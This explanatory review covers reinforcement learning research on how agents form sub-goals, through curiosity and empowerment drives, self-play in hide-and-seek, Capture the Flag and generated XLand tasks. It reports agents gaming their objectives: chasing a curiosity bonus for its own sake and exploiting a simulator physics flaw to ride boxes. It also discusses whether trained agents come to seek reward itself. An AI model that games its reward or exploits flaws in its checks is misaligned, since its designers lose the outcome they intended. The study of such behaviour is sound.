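| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
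| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The new bonus made a large difference in three of the six games and little or none in the others. The older bonus's score of 400 in Montezuma's Revenge is a real case of the noisy television problem. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the border between two rooms couldn't tell which room it would be in next. The agent with the older bonus went back and forth across the border repeatedly.

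Raising the discount factor γ for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999 also greatly improved results. This makes sense when rewards are so far apart, since a reward 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.007 when γ is 0.99 and 0.61 when it is 0.999. Raising γ for the curiosity bonus as well made the results worse.

Even without a score, agents using the new bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. But they almost never formed the sub-goal of saving keys for later. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens one door and then disappears. To finish, the agent has to get through two particular doors at the end, so it must save two keys and walk past doors that would give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave too little incentive to do this, and the agent did it only rarely, by chance. They conclude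 that the method handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans coordinated over a long time.

The agent could also pursue the bonus for its own sake. Once it had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such dangerous moments. This isn't surprising, because a curiosity bonus doesn't have the special form that leaves the best policies unchanged.

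These results are now mainly of historical interest, but *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used the same method, random network distillation, to help its agent explore Montezuma's Revenge.

### Learning progress

Another response to the noisy television is to reward improvement. If e is the model's error on some experience before it learns from it, and e′ is the error afterwards, the reward is

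r = e − e′

For the coin, both errors are 0.25, so the reward is zero. The reward is also zero for something the agent already understands, because there is no error left to remove. Only things that are both new and learnable earn a reward, and these two requirements are close to the conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for open-endedness. An agent with this drive should move on to harder material as it masters easier material, without anyone arranging the lessons.

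In practice the signal is hard to compute, because the agent has to work out how much each experience improved its model. Burda and colleagues say that such methods tend to need too much computation to scale up, which is why they tried random networks.

Learning progress also runs out. Hunger returns when an animal's blood sugar drops, but as Baldassarre points out, a drive to acquire a piece of knowledge usually goes away for good once the agent has it. In a small world the agent would eventually have nothing left to be curious about, so the world would limit curiosity just as the pebble collector's bare room limits a task reward.

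### Empowerment

Both forms of curiosity depend on what an agent has already experienced, whereas empowerment depends only on what it could do next. Salge and colleagues illustrate empowerment with things that people and animals seek, such as money, health and leadership of a gang, and suggest that all of them increase control over the world.

The definition comes from the theory of communication. Let A be the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ the situation that results. Then empowerment is

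C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if many outcomes are possible, and the second is small if the agent's choice settles which one occurs. The difference is how much somebody could learn about the action by looking at the outcome. The formula takes the maximum of this difference over all probability distributions p(a) over actions, which engineers call channel capacity.

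*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows why empowerment is defined as the maximum information over all ways of choosing actions. Suppose that 99 of an agent's 100 actions do the same thing and one does something else. If the agent picked uniformly at random, the outcome would nearly always be the same and would carry about 0.08 bits of information about the action. If it picked the unusual action half the time, the outcome would carry 1 bit, which is the correct value for an agent with two distinct choices.

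When every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of situations the agent can reach. Take a large grid on which an agent can move in four directions or stay put, and where walking into a wall leaves it in place:

| Position | Cells reachable in one step | Empowerment (bits) | Cells reachable in two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
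| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

On an empty grid, an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment will leave the corner and head for open floor. Once the walls are more than two steps away, a two-step calculation gives every nearby cell the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere.

Noise lowers empowerment, whereas it raises prediction error. If a floor is so slippery that the agent lands on a random neighbouring cell whatever it does, the outcome carries no information about which action it chose. Empowerment there is zero, so the agent will avoid the place. Salge and colleagues note that a place the agent hasn't explored properly can look just like a noisy one, so the agent may avoid somewhere that would have given it a lot of control.

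Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. The middle of the grid generally scored high and the corners low, but the place where a passenger was waiting scored higher than it otherwise would, because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere. Once the passenger was on board, the destination scored higher for the same reason. These two places match a taxi driver's sub-goals, and the scores change with the passenger's location although the formula stays the same.

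However, an agent can find the right places without doing the job. Empowerment counts what the taxi could do, and a taxi beside a waiting passenger can either pick them up or leave them, a choice it loses after the pickup. An agent that only looked for the most empowered neighbouring situation would therefore probably wait beside the passenger indefinitely, at least while the destination was too far away to be included in the count.

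### Empowerment in continuous control

Jung and colleagues also used empowerment to control three simulated machines. The first was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so it had to swing back and forth to build up energy. At each step the agent considered 125 sequences of three actions and moved towards the situation with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. The pendulum's path was almost the same as the path produced by a standard method that was given an explicit goal and calculated the best way to reach it.

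The second machine was a bicycle, which has zero empowerment once it has fallen over because no action makes any difference. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and in many of the failures it was already too late to stop the bicycle from falling. The third was a two-part gymnast that hung from a bar, swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there.

In all three experiments, the agent knew how the machine would respond to each action. The researchers also gave the gymnast a balancing action designed for positions close to the handstand. They chose the time horizon and the amount of simulated noise for each machine by trial and error. The tasks suit empowerment unusually well because in each one the position people want is also the one from which the agent can do the most. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the tasks as a class of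 problems in which the aim is to keep a system "alive".

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Five actions give 125 possible sequences over three steps but nearly 10 million over ten, and the computation grows with the square of that number. Salge and colleagues reduce it by trying only a random sample of the sequences. This works well if outcomes are about equally common, but it can miss rare ones. If 91% of sequences lead to one outcome and 1% lead to each of nine others, a sample of 100 sequences would include fewer than seven of the ten outcomes on average. The missed sequences might be the ones that open a door or build a bridge.

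With this shortcut, Salge and colleagues ran agents in a block world modelled on Minecraft, where they could rearrange their surroundings. The agents changed the world to suit their own bodies, so agents with different bodies left different structures behind. This is some evidence that a drive for control can lead to construction as well as movement, though these agents too had an exact model of the world.

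In 2023, Tiomkin and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew a general and efficient way to calculate empowerment. Their approximation works when the agent's actions have only weak effects, and they tested it on standard problems such as balancing a pendulum.

### Occupying future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, think that empowerment makes agents too predictable, because it tends to settle on a single best course. They propose that behaviour has no goal except more behaviour, in as much variety as possible and for as long as possible. Their agent maximises

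V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second how varied their results are. The weights α and β set how much each counts.

This gives the agent a reason to survive without a separate reward for survival. With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent choosing among nine moves with equal probability receives a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 per step. An agent that has run out of energy can only stay where it is, and receives nothing from then on. The agent therefore does better to give up some variety now to eat and keep moving later. This reverses Silver and colleagues' squirrel example, in which moving is a means of getting food.

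Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the idea in a world of four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. Every step used one unit of energy, and a visit to a food source restored a fixed amount. Over 50,000 steps, the agent entered all four rooms and, unless the food restored very little energy, visited every location. A second agent, rewarded for food and acting randomly just often enough to survive as long as the first, spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, moving entirely at random, starved before it had explored much of the world.

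The first agent's behaviour was context-sensitive. It went towards food with little or no variation when its energy was low, and wandered when it had plenty. The comparison with the food-seeking agent is less informative, because the first agent was rewarded for something close to visiting many places. The behaviour also came from solving the equations for a world whose rules were known, so it doesn't show that an agent could learn it by trial and error.

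This drive is only partly protected against noise. If β is above zero, random results count as variety, so the agent can be drawn to a room where its moves have random effects. The agent also needs to reach food reliably, which gives it a reason to avoid such rooms. Which influence is stronger depends on β and γ.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe simulations in which agents seem to dance, play hide-and-seek and help a pet. They say these behaviours look goal-directed "to the human eye", so the behaviours belong on the first of the three levels.

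### Directing a general drive

Anyone who agrees with Silver and colleagues that one reward is enough can object that signals such as curiosity and control don't direct an agent toward any particular task. A person who wants a robot to deliver parcels can reward deliveries, but has no way to direct a purely curious robot toward parcels. The agent that jumped over skulls and the taxi that would leave its passenger waiting are both examples of this problem.

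Supporters of general drives mostly accept the point but reply that the drives were never meant to solve a chosen task. Baldassarre suggests judging a drive in two phases. The agent first learns freely without a task, then receives tasks so that researchers can measure how much the earlier learning helps. By that standard, the evidence from 2018 is encouraging but limited. Agents that had explored the first level of Super Mario Bros. out of curiosity benefited strongly on the second level. The benefit was weaker on the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, and agents that used random features got none there.

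A compromise is to choose an agent's drives by how much they help it succeed at its task. For example, an outer process evolved the internal rewards of agents trained to play Capture the Flag.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, accept that task rewards produce narrow agents, but think that curiosity and empowerment have a similar fault, because both tie the agent to its present environment. In their example, an agent in Minecraft maximises its control over a forest by building a wooden fortress, which is useless once the agent moves to a desert. They propose rewarding the agent for control over its own knowledge instead. The agent would keep a library of skills and concepts, and get more reward if it could reliably turn them into many different new ones. This is still only a proposal, which they illustrate with an agent that learns to play melodies.

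The original problem of rare rewards has since become more pressing. Ineffable Intelligence plans to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, and such a system can't use human text to learn where success is likely.

### Skills from one hard goal

The result hardest to reconcile with this view comes from an agent with no added drive. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the correct bin. The agent received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals, and it tried to reach that final state in every attempt.

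The agent learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two networks. One turns the current situation and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future situation into a list ψ(s′). Training raises the product φ(s, a) · ψ(s′) when s′ followed in the agent's recorded experience, and lowers it when s′ comes from elsewhere in the records. The product then indicates how likely an action is to lead to a given situation. To pursue its goal, the agent favours actions for which the product is high when s′ is the goal.

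Liu and colleagues tested three tasks with the arm (placing a block in a bin, a lid on a box and a peg in a hole) and a spiral maze, each with five random starting points. Random behaviour never succeeded in 75 million steps on each arm task or 40 million in the maze. Their agent first succeeded after an average of 9,329 attempts with the block, 3,197 with the lid, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

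The agent acquired skills well before it first reached the goal. In the arm tasks, it learned to move the hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less. It did better than agents that practised on a range of easier goals chosen by people, and better than earlier methods that propose their own sub-goals or use detailed rewards.

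Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly, and they can't fully explain why it works. It may work partly because the agent learns from every attempt, including failures, since each one shows which situations follow from which actions. If so, supporters of general drives were right that agents need a signal that is informative everywhere, but that signal can come from the way the agent learns, without any reward for novelty or control. The experiments give some support to this reading. The form of the two networks mattered, and performance fell when the researchers trained the policy only on the final goal, instead of also training it to reach other situations in its records.

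The result also supports a bare win-or-loss reward less than it may seem to. The agent is given an observation of its goal, the block in its bin, which the contrastive method can compare with everything the agent has seen. A reward of +1 for winning doesn't show the agent what a win looks like, and a game like Go has a vast number of winning positions. Physics also partly explains the order in which the skills appeared, since an arm can't lift a block it hasn't reached.

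## The view that rivals and varied tasks do the work

The robot arm in Liu and colleagues' experiments explored less once it could reach its goal reliably, and a fixed task gives an agent little reason to keep exploring. Baker and colleagues address this limit of fixed tasks by keeping the reward simple and letting the problem change, as it does for animals whose predators and prey are also evolving. On this view, useful sub-goals come from the environment, and the reward can stay almost trivial.

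Silver and colleagues would accept much of this, since they also call for a rich environment that includes opponents. But someone who credits the environment would put most of the work into building it, because they expect the same reward to produce little in a static world and a lot in a changing one. The change can come from opponents who improve or from a program that generates new tasks.

### Improving opponents

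A rival can make an object valuable without any change to the object or the reward. After the preparation phase of a hide-and-seek round, 144 steps remain. If the hiders only know how to run and a seeker keeps them in view throughout, the seeker earns 144 with or without a ramp, so ramps are worthless to it. If the hiders have learned to build a closed shelter, a seeker without a ramp gets −144. A seeker that spends half the time fetching a ramp and jumping in, and then keeps the hiders in view, gets −72 + 72 = 0. Ignoring discounting, the ramp is now worth 144 points.

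The hide-and-seek agents went through six stages of this kind. They first learned to chase and run, and after about 25 million rounds the hiders began to build shelters. The seekers then learned to use ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end there. But after 380 million rounds, the seekers were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

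Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum, because each side's progress gives the other side something new to learn. Self-play also keeps the two sides at a similar level, as it did for AlphaZero. Progress is hard to see in the reward, because whatever one team gains, the other loses. For example, the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes.

The arms race also depended on large training batches and on information the agents didn't have. The standard system took 132 million rounds to reach the ramp-locking stage, and versions that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it. During training, the value function received information about the whole arena, including things that walls hid from the agents. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agents could see and kept the computing budget the same, the agents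 got no further than using ramps.

To find out whether hide-and-seek had taught anything useful elsewhere, Baker and colleagues adapted the trained agents to five new tests with the same kinds of objects. They compared them with untrained networks and with agents that had trained on a curiosity reward for reaching rarely visited situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests:

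- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking four boxes in an order they had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites

They did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. In the fifth test, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained networks, although shelters had been the hiders' main defence for most of their training.

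Agents saved from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two construction tests as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect the skills were entangled inside the network and so hard to reuse. Memory improved more steadily, with agents from the last stage doing 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. Still, over six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, the hiders seem to have learned to build shelters in hide-and-seek without gaining much general skill at building.

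### Capture the Flag and an evolved reward

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which two teams try to carry each other's flag home. Each game lasted five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the agents saw only the screen and their game points. An agent rewarded only for the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) learned nothing.

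The discount factor (γ = 0.99) probably contributed to this failure. A game had 4,500 steps, so a win had a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the first step and still only about 0.0001 a minute before the end.

The solution was to let each agent have its own internal reward. The game distinguished 13 events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged by an opponent, and each agent attached a weight to every event. Learning then worked on two levels:

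1. Within its own training, each of 30 agents learned to maximise its weighted sum of events, playing with and against others of similar skill.
2. From time to time, the system compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. A clearly weaker agent copied the stronger one's network and weights, and some of the copied weights then moved up or down by 20%.

The weights changed as the agents improved. Picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward early on and a smaller one later, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. The agents followed a teammate very often midway through training but mostly stopped later, and they defended their home base more towards the end.

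The finished agents won more often than strong human players. Two professional game testers played against a pair of them for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games on random maps. But on a fixed map, the testers studied the agents' usual routes and learned to win consistently by avoiding those routes.

These agents only weakly support the idea that a bare win or loss is sufficient when rivals are good. Wins and losses were enough to select between whole agents, but an agent couldn't learn from them alone which of its thousands of actions had helped. The designers also chose which events counted towards the internal rewards and whether each began as good or bad. Evolution changed the weights in steps of 20%, which can't turn a positive weight into a negative one, so it could adjust the size of the reward for tagging an opponent but couldn't make it a penalty.

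### Generated tasks in XLand

Capture the Flag agents met new maps in every game, but the aim was always the same. In 2021, DeepMind varied the aim as well. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues describe XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, objects and rules of the game.

A goal in XLand consists of simple statements, called predicates, which are either true (1) or false (0). They say that something is near, on, holding or seeing something else, or that it isn't. A goal can offer several options, each requiring one or more predicates to be true together. The reward at each step is

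r = max over options of (min over the predicates in that option)

Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow pyramid, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the sphere far from the pyramid, with no opponent in sight, gets max(min(1, 0), 0) = 0. If the opponent walks into view, it gets max(0, 1) = 1. A task lasts 900 steps, so an agent does well by making its goal true early and keeping it true.

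About 200 predicates, combined into goals with up to three options of three predicates each, give more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. In hide-and-seek, one of the simplest games, the seeker's goal is "see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me".

Most of these tasks are useless to any particular agent because they are far too hard or too easy. Before using a new task, the system therefore ran the agent on it ten times, did the same with a player that acted at random, and checked three things:

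- The agent rarely gets a high score, for example more than 450 out of 900, so it still has something to learn.
- The agent reliably beats the random player, for example by at least 2 points in all ten attempts, so its actions make a difference.
- The random player does badly, for example scoring less than 5.

A task fails the second check if the agent and the random player both score 0. If the agent scores 40 and the random player scores 1, the task passes all three checks until the agent gets too good at it. This resembles the learning-progress drive, but the preference for learnable material affects which tasks are chosen, not the agent's reward. The thresholds also changed, because a population of agents trained with different thresholds and the more broadly capable agents replaced the others.

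DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that agents in the fifth and final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks. Each agent had 200 billion steps of experience, which would take roughly 845 years at the simulator's normal speed.

### What the XLand agents could do

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agents on games and worlds kept out of training. The agents scored at least one point on every task that was possible for a human. That standard is easy to meet, but the agents also averaged 585 out of 900 on 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag. On a selection of these tasks, the agent reached 39% of the maximum score without practice and 77% after 30 minutes of further training. An untrained agent given the same 30 minutes reached 9%.

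Some of the behaviour was context-sensitive. In one test, an agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or next to a yellow sphere. It was heading for the floor when it saw the sphere, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. The designers had made this kind of choice easier by building a network that estimated the value of each option separately and compared the estimates.

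Another test put a purple pyramid on a high floor with no ramp, an arrangement the training program never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up. Stooke and colleagues say that the throwing might have been a search for a hidden ramp, or just a habit of stirring things up when nothing else worked. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occur consistently. The freezing is more impressive than the throwing, because the agent had to do it while the slab was in a useful position.

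In a third test, the agent had to place a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute and stopped when it found an arrangement that worked. The agent never receives its reward as an input, so it must have recognised from what it saw that it had met the goal.

The unfamiliar games shared some elements with the training games. Stooke and colleagues kept hide-and-seek out of training, but agents had played games in which one player had to see another who was doing something else. Given how XLand builds its goals, most new games are new combinations of old predicates. An agent that handles them well has learned something more general than how to play one game, but XLand doesn't test whether it could handle a kind of goal that XLand has no predicate for.

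### Adapting to hidden rules and new machines

XLand's designers tell the agent its goal, and the laws of the world stay the same. AdA, DeepMind's 2023 successor, had to discover some of the rules for itself, such as what happens when two objects touch. It got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, while its network's weights stayed fixed. Such an agent gains by using an early attempt to experiment if the results help it later. On tasks it had never seen, AdA improved over a handful of attempts, at about the speed of human players. Training had therefore given it a way of learning as well as a set of skills. The Capture the Flag agents needed a way of learning like this when the testers worked out their routes.

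Kinetix, a 2024 project by Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, comes closer to a constant objective in a varied world. It generates two-dimensional scenes out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. In every scene the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the scene, this may mean driving a car, swinging an arm or balancing something. After training on a very large number of random scenes, an agent could solve some hand-designed ones without practice, and it learned others faster than an untrained agent. Wheels and balance are not part of the objective, so the scenes must make them useful.

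### Language models that choose the tasks

Numerical checks like those in XLand can't distinguish a promising failure, such as the StarCraft battle that the troops nearly won, from a hopeless one. Pantè and colleagues tried to solve this with a small video-language model. After each round of training, the model receives a recording of the team's play, its win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It then recommends the next battle, and a matching step turns its answer into the closest valid one. They report that this produced better training sequences than either numerical scores or the same model without the videos. The recommendations took only about 1% of the training time.

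Other systems give language models more freedom. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, which Pantè and colleagues discuss, use a language model to pick tasks that are at the edge of an agent's ability and that a person would find interesting. OMNI-EPIC writes new environments as code, so it doesn't need a fixed list of them, but it only works with simulators that allow this. Dharna and colleagues (2025) combine language models with self-play, which also brings human knowledge into the contest between rivals.

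These methods make it harder to attribute an agent's behaviour to its environment alone. Training on human text gives a language model information about what people find interesting, and an agent that trains on the model's suggestions benefits from that information, even if its own reward depends only on winning or losing. STAR-MARL (2026) goes further by having a language model divide a known final task into a tree of smaller ones. If an agent trained this way learns to secure a position before attacking, the idea may have come from the language model.

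### Holding the reward fixed

Baker and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on the question. They kept the hide-and-seek reward and the batch size constant, and made the arena less and less varied:

| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
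| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Fixed | 2 |

The same reward led to six stages in some arenas and two in others, where hiders might only run away and hold up boxes as shields. This is good evidence that neither the reward nor the presence of rivals alone determines the sub-goals, since every arena had both.

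It is less clear whether variety made the difference. Fixing the team size and the boxes did no harm as long as there were random walls. Removing the walls made the arena less varied, but it also removed something to build against, and a lone hider may not have time to enclose itself completely. A better test would keep one set of walls throughout training. Baker and colleagues' simpler "quadrant" arena comes close, because its inner walls never move, although its doors and the starting positions do. Agents there still went through four stages, but they couldn't lock ramps, so the hiders learned to pull the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. The objects and walls in an arena may therefore matter as much as how often the arena changes.

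XLand provides a cleaner comparison, because the possible tasks stay the same and only their selection changes. The huge variety of tasks was of little use without the system that matched them to the agent's ability. Removing that system cut the score on the agent's weaker games (the 10th percentile) by about 65%.

Even well-chosen tasks were not enough at first. The first two generations trained on a modified reward, given for making the agent's goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This encouraged the agent to keep changing things, much as a general drive would. When Stooke and colleagues removed both this reward and the task selection, the agent learned no meaningful policy.

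Jaderberg and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison of rivals with rewards. They tested agents on a version of Capture the Flag without opponents, which none of these agents had trained on:

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Copies of itself, with the game's standard points as reward | 9 |
| A population of agents, with the same points | 14 |
| A population, with evolved internal rewards | 23 |
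| The same, with a memory that works at two speeds | 37 |

Training agents in a population instead of with copies of themselves added 5 flags, and evolving the rewards added 9. The population also tuned some settings of the learning process, so the first gain may not all come from the change of players. But the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward hardly matters once the rivals are good.

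Changing the reward in hide-and-seek also changed the agents' sub-goals. Under the original reward, hiders used boxes to shut seekers out. In one variant, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The hiders then used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

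### Where the novelty stops

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their environment allows a limited number of strategies and that the agents would probably never get past six stages. The last two stages depended on a flaw in the simulator. Agents could move without touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and make it slide. Locking every box was therefore a sensible precaution, but it would be pointless if boxes couldn't carry riders. The agents were good at finding such flaws, and competition rewards any strategy that works, including exploiting them.

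The same limit applies to generated tasks. XLand has four shapes, three colours and a fixed stock of landscape tiles, and the new tasks AdA met over a month came from a space of 25 billion. More combinations don't necessarily give an agent new kinds of things to learn. XLand agents also walked into chasms they couldn't climb out of, and no training world had contained an inescapable place.

Supporters of this view can reply that these are limits of particular simulators, and that a richer simulator would extend them. Stooke and colleagues similarly describe their process as limited only by what the environment and the network can express. But that is still a limit, and so far people have had to extend it by adding new objects, rules and predicates. A language model that writes environments could do some of this work, but it would still need a simulator able to run what it wrote.

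## The view that the goals are read into the behaviour

When the XLand agent threw objects around until a slab landed where it could serve as a ramp, Stooke and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was searching for a way up or just moving things around. Sceptics think such uncertainty is common. People readily attribute goals to movement that looks purposeful, and researchers tend to show the clips that look most purposeful. On this view, reward and competition may well explain the behaviour, but the sub-goals exist only in people's descriptions of it.

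Selecting clips can make aimless behaviour look planned. Suppose an agent pushes boxes around at random and happens to block a doorway in 1% of rounds. Someone who watches 500 rounds has a better than 99% chance of seeing this at least once, and the clip will look like a plan. This can't explain ramp-locking in hide-and-seek, because Baker and colleagues measured it statistically. For regular behaviour like that, sceptics have another explanation, a large stock of learned rules that link situations to responses:

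- If a ramp is in view and the seekers aren't moving, walk to the ramp.
- If a loose ramp is within reach, drag it to the edge.
- If the ramp is at the edge, lock it.

Training could strengthen each rule separately, because hiders tended to do well in rounds when they followed it. Together the rules produce the same behaviour in the clip as a plan to keep the ramp from the seekers would, but none of them involves a shelter or anyone climbing into it.

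The online critique *AlphaStar* similarly argues that DeepMind's 2019 program of that name, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had no representation of thoughts like "if I did this, they could do that". Many versions competed during training, and those with an answer to a common strategy replaced those without one. In one game, the program trapped its new units behind its own factories. It could have lifted a factory out of the way, but instead it destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units had left.

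That mistake is easier to explain by a habit of building factories than by an aim of getting units to the battle. The mistake isn't decisive evidence, because people with real aims make silly mistakes too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could in principle find.

### A vehicle with two sensors

In a 1984 book of thought experiments, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed that a very simple machine can appear to seek something. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and brighter light makes that wheel turn faster.

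Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 8 and the right one reads 4. The right wheel then turns at speed 8 and the left at speed 4, which steers the vehicle left, towards the lamp. Once it faces the lamp, the readings are equal and it drives straight ahead, speeding up as it gets closer. If the lamp moves, the vehicle turns to follow it. With uncrossed wires, the vehicle turns away from lamps. Braitenberg described the crossed vehicle as aggressive and the uncrossed one as a coward.

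At any moment the vehicle contains two brightness readings, and neither represents the aim of reaching a lamp. Yet it can reach lamps in countless positions, including ones nobody has tried. Success in new situations is therefore weak evidence of an aim by itself. Having an aim makes a difference when the usual method fails. If a sheet of glass blocks the way to the lamp, the vehicle will keep pushing against it, while an animal that wanted to reach the lamp would probably look for a way around.

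### Goals as a way of predicting

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, somebody could predict a chess program's next move from its code or the physics of its chips, but it is usually much easier to assume that the program wants to win and look for a good move. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

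Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that if several descriptions predict a system's behaviour equally well, each in its own context, all are equally valid, and there is no further fact about which goal the system really has.

Even on this view, goals aren't arbitrary. If the description "keeps ramps away from the seekers" predicts a hider's movements better than "likes corners" does, that is a fact about the hider and doesn't depend on who is watching. But predicting behaviour well supports only the first of the three levels of claim, the one about description.

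### What reward does to a network

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects the assumption that an agent must want what its training rewards. Inferring sub-goals directly from the reward depends on this assumption: an agent rewarded for winning must want to win, so its preparations must be steps in a plan to win. Alex Turner was also the lead author on the theorem about keeping options open.

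He argues that reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. For example, a person might train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot succeeds, its active computations are mostly about recognising rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin, so these get stronger. If none of its computations are about the button, there are none about the button to strengthen. The robot might later learn exactly how the button works and still not want anyone to press it.

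One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but didn't produce people who care mainly about it.

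Another objection rests on theorems guaranteeing that some learning methods find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to favour actions that led to higher reward. The hide-and-seek agents learned this way. AlphaZero fits the argument less well, because it searches for moves that make a win more likely. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern countered that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning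 begins.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "goal" having two meanings. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning. After training stops, only the first can still guide what the agent does. A sub-goal is a goal in the first sense, while Turner's argument is mainly about how the measure of success relates to goals in that sense.

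The argument helps sceptics because it gives a reason not to infer an agent's plan directly from its reward. But Turner isn't sceptical about goals in general, because he expects the robot to end up caring about rubbish being in bins. By the same reasoning, a hider might come to value locked ramps for their own sake. It would then have a real goal, but it might keep locking ramps even when this was useless.

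### The ape-language comparison

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every session, analysed the results statistically, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange, in no grammatical order. Nim may simply have learned that making lots of signs brought food sooner.

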